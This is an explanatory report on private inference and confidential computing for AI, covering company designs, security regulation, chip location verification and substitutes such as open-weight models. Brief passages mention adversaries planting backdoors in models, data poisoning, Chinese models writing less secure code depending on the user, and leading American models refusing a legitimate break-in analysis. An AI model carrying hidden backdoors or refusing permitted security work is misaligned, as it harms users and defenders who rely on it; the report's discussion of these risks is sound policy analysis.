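### Apple's move to Google Cloud

In June 2026 Apple extended the system to data centers it does not own. It had built its newest models with technology from Google's Gemini, and it now runs the most demanding tasks on NVIDIA GPUs in Google Cloud. Its own servers remain in use, according to InfoQ (2026). Private inference is harder in Google Cloud because Google runs the data centers and Intel and NVIDIA make the processors, whereas Apple controls the chips, operating system and data centers behind its own servers.

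Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two additions that deal with this. The first is a ledger of every Google machine in the system. Apple can add entries to it, but nobody can remove them without being detected. The ledger is meant to counter supply-chain attacks, in which someone tampers with a machine or swaps it before it enters service.

The second addition requires software attestation to trace back to at least two roots of trust from independent vendors for any component that could leak user data if compromised. If each root had a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and the failures were unrelated, the chance of both failing that year would be one in 10,000. Real failures are probably correlated, since an intruder in the server room can attack both chips. Google also supplies Titan, one of the system's security chips. Where Titan is one of the two roots, protection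 against Google itself depends on the other root.

Apple adds that it does not rely on TEEs alone. It treats the software outside the TEE as another possible threat to the user and opens it to inspection too. Google Cloud worked with Apple on an open-source version of the software that runs the host machines. The system keeps its attested keys in a separate confidential virtual machine that receives no outside input, so a flaw in the code that reads requests should not expose them. Devices accept only software that Apple has approved, which keeps Google from substituting its own.

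Apple was still phasing in these protections during a preview over the summer of 2026, so early users did not have all of them. Ernst & Young's audit period had also ended before the announcement.

### Google and Meta

Google and Meta have their own systems in production. Google's Private AI Compute, announced in November 2025, runs Gemini models for features on its Pixel phones. Meta's Private Processing, announced in April 2025, applies AI to WhatsApp messages, for example to summarise unread group chats. WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so only the phones in the conversation can read them. An ordinary server could not summarise them without breaking that guarantee, so WhatsApp is perhaps the clearest example of a product that needs private inference.

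The two companies differ mainly in whose hardware they use. Google runs its models on TPUs, AI chips it designs, so a Pixel owner relies on one company for the AI chip, the data center and the model. Meta uses TEEs in AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs. A Meta employee who wanted to read a message would have to defeat hardware another company designed, or get harmful software past the checks. Like Apple, Meta sends requests through an outside relay to hide who made them.

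### OpenAI and Anthropic

Apple, Google and Meta mostly use private inference for features of their own products, while OpenAI wants to offer it to businesses. OpenAI showed Private Inference at its developer conference on 29 September 2026 and has been testing it with a small group of customers since November. Faisal reports that prompts and answers stay encrypted outside attested hardware environments, which OpenAI's engineers are not supposed to be able to see inside. A companion system screens for misuse without storing customers' data at OpenAI.

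OpenAI's ambitions go beyond the test, and one of its job advertisements describes a team that works on keeping users' data private "even from OpenAI" in ChatGPT, future consumer devices and the service for software developers. But IT Home, a Chinese technology site, noted in November that the company had not disclosed the technical design, the customers in the test, the launch date or the price.

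Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a design, not a product. Most of the software that runs Claude stays outside the trusted part, where engineers can change it often. A small loader in a separate virtual machine is the only part of the inference server that can read prompts or weights. To the rest of the software, the loader looks like an AI chip. The loader runs only programs signed by a secure build server, which ensures that several engineers have reviewed the code. A key server checks the loader's attestation before releasing any keys.

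The design leaves two gaps for a customer who doesn't want to trust anyone. When Anthropic published the design, not all AI chips supported confidential computing, so the company said it would rely for the time being on the operators of its machines for physical and hypervisor security. Customers would therefore still have to trust the operator, which a TEE is supposed to make unnecessary. The key server also controls which software may read the data, so if Anthropic runs it, customers have to trust Anthropic. The company was exploring having other parties control key servers, but it called the design a sketch and said it was too early to forecast any product.

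Cohere, a smaller model developer, has gone further in documenting a product. Its *Security Model* lists Cohere's own privileged employees among the attackers that the system should defend against, and it also lists the remaining risks, including attacks that need deep physical access to the hardware. According to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, a service run by Intel, rather than Cohere, checks the attestation. On machines with Intel processors, though, this means Intel is checking hardware it made.

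| System | Who should be unable to read the data | What outsiders can inspect | What users still take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, Private Cloud Compute | Everyone but the user, including Apple | Released software, a log of hashes, some source code, a simulated server | Chip makers, hardware checks, releases that are not yet public |
| Google, Private AI Compute | Everyone but the user, including Google | A technical description and an outside firm's review | Google as chip designer and operator, and the reviewers it hired |
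| Meta, Private Processing | Everyone but the user, including Meta and WhatsApp | A technical description and hashes in an outside ledger | AMD, NVIDIA, and the company that runs the relay |
| OpenAI, Private Inference | Everyone but the customer, including OpenAI | Little so far, though OpenAI promises verification | Most of the design |
| Anthropic, published design | Everyone outside the approved software | The published design | Machine operators, and whoever runs the key server |

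### Models on the customer's own machines

The same hardware makes a second market possible, in which a developer brings a proprietary model to the data by installing it on a machine the customer owns. The TEE keeps the customer from copying the weights. The developer could also place copies with small local data centers, which would give users faster answers.

Suppose a hospital wants a frontier model to draft discharge summaries and warn of dangerous drug combinations, but its rules don't allow patient records to leave its network. Private inference at the developer's data center would break those rules, because the records would still leave the network, even though they were encrypted. The developer would not normally give the hospital the model's weights, because the hospital, or anyone who broke into its network, could copy them.

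With confidential computing, the developer can send the hospital an encrypted model. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes encrypting the entire software package so that it runs only in a TEE that has passed attestation. The hospital installs the package on a server with suitable GPUs, and the developer's key server then releases the decryption key to that server. The model runs inside the hospital, but the hospital's administrators can't read its weights.

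The hospital also needs assurance that the program won't send records back to the developer. It can have an expert read the loader's source code, compile it and compare the hashes. Its doctors' computers can check the server's attestation before sending the server anything. As an extra precaution, the hospital can set its firewall to block all the server's outside connections except the one to the key server, and block that one too once the key has arrived.

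The largest models may not fit on one protected server. They have hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic. At one byte each, a trillion parameters take up one terabyte. NVIDIA's first servers with eight Blackwell GPUs had about 1.4 terabytes of GPU memory, enough to hold that model and leave room for the patients' records. A model with three trillion parameters would need at least three such servers, but each server's encrypted links connect only its own eight GPUs. The hospital would then need a smaller model, larger equipment, or another protected way to connect the servers. In January 2026 NVIDIA announced the Vera Rubin NVL72, a full rack of equipment that extends the protection across 72 linked GPUs.

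The arrangement also gives the developer leverage over the hospital. A TEE loses its memory when it restarts, so the hospital's machine has to request the key again, and the developer can refuse if the hospital has stopped paying. If the key server is down at that point, doctors lose access to the model even if the hospital has paid. The contract would have to cover this, perhaps by requiring a second key server under independent control.

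The developer's risk is that the machine sits in the hospital's building for years, where anyone with time and equipment can attack the hardware. Some attacks on TEEs require this physical access. A model in 100 hospitals gives thieves 100 places to try, and a single success exposes the weights. Encryption doesn't prevent distillation either. A developer that regards its newest model as a target for foreign states therefore has good reason to keep it in-house and send hospitals an older one. There would still be a market for the older model, but the hospital would not get the frontier model it wanted.

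### Who is paying

Most of the evidence for demand comes from companies that benefit if others believe the demand exists. NVIDIA sells the GPUs in Apple's expanded system, Google sells the cloud service, and Apple sells the devices. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* points out that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and competing with Anthropic for business customers when it previewed its privacy measures in August. These interests don't make the companies' technical descriptions false, and outsiders can check some of those descriptions, but they can't check a claim that customers are waiting to buy.

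The companies' spending is better evidence than their announcements. Apple designed servers and an operating system for private inference, then rebuilt much of the system for another company's data centers, so it presumably thinks its customers care about privacy. But Apple does not sell Private Cloud Compute separately, so iPhone sales can't show what the privacy is worth to buyers. WhatsApp users pay nothing for Meta's version, and Apple and Google have not disclosed the financial terms of their arrangement.

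There are few named business customers. BetaNews' *Near AI's confidential computing platform lets companies run AI models securely* (2025) reports that the browser maker Brave uses a private inference service from Near AI for its assistant, Leo, but does not mention what Brave pays. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026) includes praise for OpenAI from the security chief of Abridge, a health-care company. The praise shows that such a customer cares how OpenAI handles its data, but it concerns the misuse screening and does not mention paying for Private Inference.

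Some evidence points against this view. By August 2026 Anthropic's revenue was reportedly running at $65 billion a year, although its design for private inference was still a sketch when the company last described it. Many businesses evidently accept a contract and ordinary security. In September Anthropic offered business customers another kind of control, letting them keep their data in their own cloud accounts and encrypt it with their own keys. Anthropic doesn't charge for this, though customers pay their cloud company's fees, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026).

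Offering private inference at no extra charge can still be profitable. Suppose a provider has 100 customers who each pay $1 million a year, and 10 more would join on the same terms if they could have private inference. Offering it would bring in another $10 million a year, even if none of the 110 paid extra for privacy. If half of that were profit before the cost of the protection, the provider could spend up to $5 million a year on it without losing money. Demand of this kind would lead providers to adopt private inference without charging separately for it. But the case depends on how many customers stay away because they can't get private inference, and no provider has published that number.

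There is little evidence yet that customers pay for the checking itself. In *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, Miller (2026) examined small providers that market themselves on private inference, including Near AI, Phala and Venice. Miller found only one professional audit of the software they depend on, from 2025, and no rewards for outsiders who report flaws in their services. Volunteers do most of the reviewing, and they have missed serious flaws. Customers who valued verified privacy highly would have reason to pay for audits or insist that providers do so. Contracts that require attestation and an independent audit would be stronger evidence of demand, especially if they came from hospitals and banks that had previously refused to use an outside model.

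## The view that law and government must create the demand

Supporters of a third view doubt that developers or their customers will pay for enough protection, so they want governments to require it, buy it or build it. They cite two well-known market failures, one on the developer's side and one on the buyer's.

### Why developers and buyers may stop short

A developer deciding how much to spend on security considers what it would lose from a theft, but a theft can also hurt other people. If a foreign state steals a model and uses it to break into hospitals, the hospitals and their patients bear the damage. Economists call this kind of harm to outsiders an externality. Nevo gives the example of an adversary that plants a backdoor in an American model for use in a future war. The backdoor doesn't reduce the developer's profits in peacetime, so the developer has little financial reason to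 look for it.

Suppose a set of protections costs $100 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 5% to 1%. A theft would cost the developer $1 billion and everyone else $4 billion. On average, the protections save the developer 0.04 × $1 billion = $40 million a year, which is less than they cost, so the developer does not buy them. When everyone else's losses are included, the protections save 0.04 × $5 billion = $200 million a year, twice what they cost.

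These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on the $4 billion that outsiders stand to lose. If that loss were less than $1.5 billion, the protections would fail the public test too, and a law requiring them would waste money. Nobody has a good estimate of the real figure.

Liability is an alternative to regulation. If courts could make the developer pay more than $1.5 billion of the outsiders' losses, it would buy the protections without being required to, and it could choose the method. But liability works only if someone notices the theft and can trace the later harm back to it.

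Nevo adds that competition discourages security spending, because a company that slows its research to protect it falls behind rivals that don't. If a law slowed every American developer by one month, none would fall behind another, which would remove much of the disadvantage. They would still lose ground to Chinese developers, whom American law doesn't bind.

Customers could in theory correct some of this by paying more for secure providers, but they can't see how secure a provider is. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970, with used cars as his example. Suppose good security costs a provider $20,000 a year per customer, and a customer would pay $30,000 more for a provider known to have it. If half the providers have it and nobody can tell which, a customer will pay only about $15,000 extra to any of them. The secure providers then lose $5,000 on each customer, while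 the careless ones collect the same $15,000 without providing good security. Some secure providers cut back on security, customers learn to expect less, and the premium shrinks further.

Remote attestation partly solves this by letting a customer check which code a server is running, but it doesn't show whether the provider vets its staff or would notice an intruder. IAPS therefore wants a public security standard for AI data centers, which would let companies credibly show investors, insurers and customers how secure they are. Governments could also refer to it in purchasing and export rules. A voluntary standard might be enough to help buyers, but it would not reduce outsiders' losses.

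### Security duties in force and on the way

The EU's AI Act sets separate security duties for high-risk systems and for the most capable general-purpose models. High-risk systems include those that employers use in hiring and those that banks use to assess borrowers. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, such systems need an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity, with measures against data poisoning, breaches of confidentiality and inputs that trick the model. The measures should fit the system's risks and context.

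Article 55 covers what the Act calls general-purpose models with systemic risk. Their developers must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). A recital mentions theft and accidental leaks, and suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets (text on artificialintelligenceact.eu). Recitals explain the law but create no duties.

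Neither article requires TEEs or names a security level. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) found legal shortcomings in both. A developer can't tell whether "adequate" means keeping out criminals or China's intelligence services, which are two levels apart on RAND's scale.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is more specific. Developers can use it to show that they comply with Article 55 until Europe has a formal technical standard. A developer that signs the chapter on safety and security must say which attackers its defences are meant to stop, and these must include insiders and outside groups without state backing. For unreleased weights, the chapter calls for a register of every stored copy, encryption in storage and in transit, and confidential computing in attested TEEs "as appropriate".

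The code comes closer to requiring TEEs than any other text here, but signatories can substitute other measures that achieve the same objective. The March 2025 draft had set RAND's SL3 or an equivalent as the minimum, but the final version doesn't specify a level. It also exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are public. Since open-weight models are only months behind the best, a developer's duty under the code to protect a given model may last only months. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it.

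California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorized modification or transfer, including by its own staff. The law leaves the choice of methods to the developer, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For the developer in the example above, a single fine of that size would be 1% of a year's spending on protection, so the fine alone would not change its decision.

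The US government has more influence over companies that sell to it. Section 1513 of the defense policy act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, orders the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it acquires and to make contractors follow it. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) reproduces the text. The framework covers weights, training data and algorithms, and must address insider threats, data poisoning, tampering and theft. Its strictest tier must give protection similar to that of national security systems, the government's term for computers that handle intelligence and military command. This is probably the most demanding security requirement in any of these laws, but the Pentagon must also weigh it against the drawbacks of slowing AI down.

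Congress set no deadline for the framework but asked for a progress update by 16 June 2026. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that an earlier cybersecurity scheme for defense contractors began with the 2020 act and became final only in the autumn of 2025. The law firm also expects the new requirements to influence security practice outside defense, because the Pentagon buys so much.

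| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires | TEEs | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | "Appropriate" cybersecurity | Not mentioned | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | "Adequate" protection of model and infrastructure | Not mentioned | Applies since August 2025 |
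| EU code of practice | Developers that sign it | A stated security goal and a list of measures | "As appropriate" | Voluntary |
| California SB 53 | The largest developers | A published framework, which they must follow | Not mentioned | In force |
| US defense act, section 1513 | AI contractors to the Pentagon | A framework for the Pentagon to write | Not mentioned | Law, with no deadline for the framework |

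### The Digital Omnibus

Article 15 was due to apply to many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved that date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those that screen job applicants. High-risk AI built into regulated products generally has until 2 August 2028. According to Mondaq (2026), the EU postponed the dates because national authorities and technical standards were not ready, and the requirements remain. Most duties to disclose or mark AI output kept their August 2026 date.

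The delay to the high-risk dates removes any legal reason for a company that sells hiring software to pay for Article 15 security before late 2027. It matters less to a company buying servers that it will still use in 2028, because adding protection later costs more. It barely affects the companies with the most to protect, because the duties for the most capable models don't depend on those dates.

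The missing standards may affect demand more than the sixteen-month extension. Until engineers know what "appropriate" means in practice, a cautious company could buy TEEs and later find that auditors care about something else. Clear standards could lead companies to order sooner, even with the later deadline. If the standards are delayed again, companies may reasonably expect another extension.

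### Official advice on data

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and Britain issued joint guidance called *AI Data Security*. It recommends that organisations track the provenance of their data, and proposes a signed ledger that lets people add entries but not change old ones. It also recommends that they process the data on trusted infrastructure, using secure enclaves (another name for TEEs).

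One threat the guidance describes shows why a developer might want such records. Large image collections are often lists of web addresses from which each developer downloads the pictures. If the domain name of one of those sites lapses, an attacker can buy it and substitute different pictures for everyone who downloads the collection afterwards. The guidance recommends that whoever compiles the list publish a hash of each file so that developers can detect the swap.

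This advice is voluntary, and a developer that ignores it today faces no penalty. It could still affect purchases if insurers, courts or large customers came to treat it as the ordinary standard of care, but that would take time.

### Government as builder

Governments can also pay for protection directly. Nevo's essay proposes a national program, led from the White House, to make SL5 available within a few years. The aim, which Nevo calls optionality, is to have the tools ready in case AI becomes critical to national security, without requiring companies to use them immediately.

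The program would begin with a feasibility study and small pilot facilities that only run finished models. Full-scale data centers would follow at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and public-private partnerships would operate them, much as contractors run the Energy Department's national laboratories. Government teams can imitate a hostile state more closely than a commercial testing firm can, so teams from the NSA, the CIA and US Cyber Command would attack important AI systems every quarter, using unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' passwords.

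Another part of the program would fund research on confidential computing and attestation for AI hardware, along with defences against physical attack. The government already has anti-tamper technology, some of which it has kept from industry, and Nevo wants agencies to license or release more of it. If public money halved the price of the protections in the example above, they would still cost the developer $50 million a year for a $40 million benefit, but a developer with slightly more to lose would buy them without a mandate.

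Nevo also noted that in 2025 Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could eventually help cause mass casualties, and OpenAI did not commit to any concrete security benchmark for models that raised the risk of biological or chemical terrorism. The reported ratings from December 2026 were at or just below SL3, which suggests that voluntary effort still leaves companies vulnerable to attack by capable states.

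Some members of Congress want to go further than section 1513. A Senate bill, S. 4656, would apply to companies that supply the Pentagon with frontier models, and the incidents it covers include theft of model weights and unauthorized access to them (GovInfo). An amendment drafted in June and posted by the House Rules Committee (2026) would have officials define which AI systems would gravely threaten national security if an adversary stole them. Officials could borrow from the rules that protect nuclear weapons secrets, and would assess the value of a centralized, highly secure facility. Neither proposal had become law by early December.

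### Chips that can prove where they are

The bills closest to passing concern chips, mainly because of smuggling. The US forbids selling its best AI chips to China, yet the Financial Times found that more than $1 billion worth of NVIDIA chips reached the country in three months of 2025. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports tracking, also cites a Reuters report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained a model on smuggled Blackwell chips.

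In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of IAPS described how chips are usually smuggled into China. A shell company in a third country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to as many as 10,000. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, has too few people to track them all.

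A chip that can attest to its identity can also help prove its location. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with its built-in secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long the round trip took. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 2 milliseconds going each way, so the chip is within 400 kilometers of the server.

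The chip is usually closer than the reply time implies, because cables take detours and the chip needs time to sign. A smuggler can delay a reply to make a chip look farther away, but can't make the signal arrive sooner than physics allows. Kuala Lumpur is about 2,500 kilometers from Shenzhen, so a signal sent over fiber from a server in Kuala Lumpur to a chip in Shenzhen and back would take at least 25 milliseconds. A decoy computer in Malaysia wouldn't help, because it would have to forward each number to the chip in China for signing.

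The method has limits. A 400-kilometer circle around Hanoi includes part of China, so near a border the check needs faster replies or several servers whose circles overlap. A chip in a permitted location may fail the check if its connection is slow. A chip that its owner has disconnected from the internet will not reply, which gives inspectors a reason to visit but doesn't show where the chip is. Anyone who extracts a chip's secret key can send valid replies from another location.

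Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, points out that engineers have already demonstrated location checks on H100s. These checks use the same attestation as confidential computing. A hospital uses attestation to keep the machine's operator from reading the hospital's records, while an export official uses it to keep the operator from moving the machine. Both uses require a key that the operator can't extract, so a law requiring location checks would also give chip makers a reason to strengthen the part of the chip that private inference depends on.

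### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require exporters to show that their AI chips have not ended up in prohibited locations. The bill was introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025).

The bill would create less demand for secure hardware than its name suggests. In June, its House sponsor offered a version as an amendment to the annual defense bill (Huizenga 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). The Commerce Department would have a year to issue a final rule and could accept several methods. The timing check described above would qualify, but so would on-site audits, or regular statements from a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for, if it keeps secure control of them.

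Huizenga's text does not direct the department to require kill switches, features that limit what a chip can do, or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. Chips inside the US are exempt. The department could demand stronger mechanisms later, after studying them. It could also waive the requirements, but only after finding both that they unduly burdened American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and that its existing export-control powers had not dealt with foreign chips that escape the rules. So at first, exporters would mostly use features that chips already have, or send inspectors.

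By 4 December 2026 the bill was close to passing. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, had agreed the day before to include it in the final defense bill. Two related bills on chip exports and chipmaking equipment were also to be included, and people familiar with the talks said the texts had changed little. Both chambers still had to pass the defense bill, as they have every year for half a century, and President Trump had to sign it. In November the White House had engaged with lawmakers on the measures without endorsing them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

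Chip companies have fought the idea. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA and AMD, called the features "complex, costly, and unproven" and said that rushing to require them could damage global trust in American chips, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. The worry about trust has some basis. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged tracking and shutdown functions in one of its chips. A foreign buyer who suspects that the US government can monitor its data center may choose a Chinese chip, to which no American checks would apply.

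The claim that tracking is unproven has weakened since, partly because of NVIDIA itself. In December 2025 it announced monitoring software, later called Fleet Intelligence, as an optional service for data center owners. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require the software at neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the US. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the free tool can verify where a customer's chips are and already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs.

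That is a small number when single clusters contain hundreds of thousands of chips. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that NVIDIA gave neither a timetable nor the exact method for checking location. The software can cryptographically confirm the identity of Blackwell and newer GPUs but not of the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Smugglers are also unlikely to use software that reports to NVIDIA, so the tool is most useful where a missing report leads to an inspection.

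The timing of the announcement is still good evidence that government creates demand. NVIDIA made the tool compulsory three days before its chief executive faced a Senate hearing on smuggling, when the Chip Security Act was already in the Senate's defense bill. One of its resellers gave a similar reason for adopting it. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, which sells servers in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would install the software if that helped its customers get approval for GPUs. He also complained that honest customers who had already passed screening now faced another compliance requirement.

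The cost to companies is uncertain. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the bill would cost BIS $12 million through 2031, for the equivalent of ten employees. It estimated that the bill's mandate would cost private companies less than $214 million a year, but that figure covers only requests for information from companies that don't need an export license. Conditions attached to export licenses don't legally count as mandates, so the estimate leaves out most of what location checks would cost exporters.

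A chip's location doesn't show who is using it. Chinese companies can rent American chips in Southeast Asia over the internet without importing any. In November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring licenses to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, partly to stop this. Paying whistleblowers is a cheaper way to find smugglers, and an employee of a shell company may know more about a shipment than anyone could learn from the chips themselves. In May the Senate passed a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines that result from their information, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

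### The case against rules

Critics of security mandates object that fixed rules age quickly. Suppose a regulator in 2024 had required companies to protect their weights with the best GPU then on sale. Companies would have bought H100s, which do not encrypt their memory, and the rule would have needed rewriting as soon as Blackwell arrived. The Pentagon's earlier scheme for contractors took almost six years to become final, which is longer than the time since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

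Lawmakers can avoid this by writing in general terms, as the EU did with "adequate" and "appropriate", but then a developer can claim that almost any defence complies. A rule that sets a goal and requires outside experts to attack the system would go out of date more slowly than a list of products. It would also cost more to enforce, and few people outside intelligence agencies can convincingly imitate a top state attacker.

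Compliance can also take the place of security. A company that must pass an audit will spend first on whatever the auditor checks, even if its engineers think the worst weakness is somewhere else. SB 53 creates a subtler version of this problem by exposing developers to fines if they don't follow the frameworks they publish, which gives them a reason to promise less. But publication also lets customers and journalists compare companies, which may push developers to promise more. Even strict, well-funded rules don't guarantee security, since, as IAPS acknowledges, foreign hackers frequently breach high-security government systems.

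The cost of compliance also falls hardest on small companies. If the paperwork and audits for a rule cost $20 million a year, a developer with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.2% of its revenue on them, and one with $100 million spends 20%. Large companies could welcome such a rule because it keeps out competitors. Lawmakers can exempt small developers, as California did with its $500 million revenue threshold. But a revenue-based exemption could also cover a small company that rents out a large developer's model, which may hold a copy of the weights worth as much to a thief as the original.

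## The view that cheaper substitutes will serve most users

Sceptics accept that AI users want privacy but doubt that many will need special hardware, such as trusted execution environments (TEEs), to get it. Companies already keep their email, payroll and customer lists on other companies' computers, and rely on contracts, audits and the provider's reputation to protect them. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from customers who rely on the same protections. Buyers who want more protection can download an open-weight model and run it themselves. On this view, TEEs will matter only to the few users who need a closed model and can't trust the company that runs it.

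### Promises, audits and reputation

A law firm that asks a model to review a merger agreement probably also has the agreement in a cloud mailbox, a document store and a backup. A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects the copy on the model's server, which may be needed for only a few seconds, but not the others, so an intruder would go after the mailbox. If the firm accepts a contract as enough protection for its mailbox, it has little reason to demand more from its AI provider.

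Such a contract, which courts enforce, typically limits what the provider may do with the records, often forbids training on them, and requires the provider to report a breach. US health privacy law and European data protection law require such contracts even when the provider uses a TEE. US health regulators expect a hospital to have one even with a cloud company that stores only encrypted patient records and has no key. For the hospital, a TEE is therefore an expense on top of the contract.

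A contract mostly helps after the harm is done. The customer first has to discover the breach, and many contracts cap damages at about a year's fees. Under such a cap, a bank that pays $1 million a year and loses $20 million in a leak might recover only $1 million.

Under no-retention terms, the provider agrees not to store prompts and answers after it replies. This protects customers from later thefts and court orders because there is no stored record to steal or hand over. In 2025 the court in the New York Times lawsuit ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect business customers who used its no-retention service, so for them a contract term gave much of the protection that private inference is meant to give. But customers can't see whether the provider really deletes their data, and the prompt is still readable in memory while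 the model works on it. Some providers also keep data when they suspect misuse.

Outside auditors can check some of this. In a SOC 2 audit, which is a common type, an accounting firm examines whether a company's security controls worked over several months. The firm has a reputation to protect, but the company it audits pays its fee. Auditors usually test samples. If 10 of 10,000 accesses to customer records were improper and the auditors examined 25 at random, they would have about a 2.5% chance of seeing at least one improper access. They are much more likely to notice a missing approval process than an employee who bypassed one.

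Concern for its reputation similarly discourages a provider from reading prompts. If a provider had a one in five chance of being caught and would lose $1 billion in profit as a result, reading prompts would have to be worth more than $200 million to it. An employee who sells one client's merger plans risks losing a job and perhaps going to prison, but wouldn't bear the $1 billion loss. Reputation therefore restrains a provider's managers more than its staff, and it doesn't restrain hackers at all.

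### A model on one's own machine

A user can run an open-weight model without an outside operator. The user downloads the weights, checks their hash against the published one, and loads them onto a machine they control. Prompts and answers stay on that machine, and the user needs no attestation to know who runs it. A firewall can permanently block every outside connection, whereas a hospital running a licensed closed model would need to let its server fetch a new key after each restart.

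The user's own administrators can still read everything, and a small company may guard its server less well than a cloud provider would. The model itself may also be unsafe. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* reports that several Chinese models write less secure code depending on who the user is, which a matching hash wouldn't reveal.

Users also give up less quality by choosing a cheaper substitute than they once did. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released its open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026. Rogin and Frankel's *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* reports that the model scored 57 on an index combining about a dozen benchmarks, three points below the best closed American model.

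Open weights protect privacy only if the user also controls the machine. In February 2025 South Korea temporarily pulled DeepSeek's app from its app stores after finding that the Chinese developer had sent user data to firms in China and the US without consent, according to Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn't invited*. A Korean company could have avoided those transfers by running DeepSeek's weights on its own isolated server. Many companies instead rent open-weight models from hosts such as Amazon, Microsoft or Together AI. The host can read the prompts, as the provider of a closed model could, so the customer again needs a contract or a TEE.

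### Price or privacy?

The chairs of the House Committee on Homeland Security and House Select Committee on China (2026) reported on 20 November that American companies increasingly use Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap, customizable and competitive with leading American systems. Their investigation examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, maker of the coding tool Cursor. According to Uren's *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (2026), all three said they choose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. The table adds details from Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) and three more companies from Straight Arrow News.

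| Company | Chinese model | Use | Reason that stands out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Alibaba's Qwen | Customer support, including an assistant with about 80,000 interactions a day | Freedom to adapt the model |
| Anysphere | Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 | Base for its own coding model | Performance, cost, speed and flexibility |
| DoorDash | 25 model families | Various, most of them easy to move to another model | Performance, cost, speed and flexibility |
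| Coinbase | Not named | Everyday business workloads | Cost: AI spending fell by nearly half |
| Lindy, an AI start-up | DeepSeek | All the work it had sent to Claude | Cost: possible savings of millions |
| Hugging Face | GLM 5.2 | Analysing a break-in | Leading American models refused the task |

None of these reasons is privacy, and the way companies run the models suggests that privacy usually isn't the main motive. Airbnb runs Qwen on a service provider's machines in the US, so an outside company still operates the model. OpenRouter is a service that passes prompts on to different models, and Uren reports that 60% of American requests through it in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. A company that uses OpenRouter to reach a hosted model shows its prompts to both OpenRouter and the host. But buyers who care most about privacy would run models on their own machines,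 and OpenRouter's figures don't include them.

Straight Arrow News reports that Chinese models cost as little as 18 cents per million tokens (the word fragments that models process), while comparable American models cost about $4. These prices are for hosted models. Uren notes that the House investigation did not evaluate the cost of running a model in-house, which depends heavily on how busy the machine is. For example, a server that costs $20 an hour and can produce 10,000 tokens a second, or 36 million an hour, would cost about 56 cents per million tokens at full capacity. If it were busy only 5% of the time, it would cost about $11 per million, more than the American service. A company that keeps a server with so little use is probably paying for privacy or control.

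In *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), Mark Montgomery of the think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies says that companies will always ignore security to save money up front. If he is right, most businesses will use trusted execution environments only if doing so adds almost nothing to the price.

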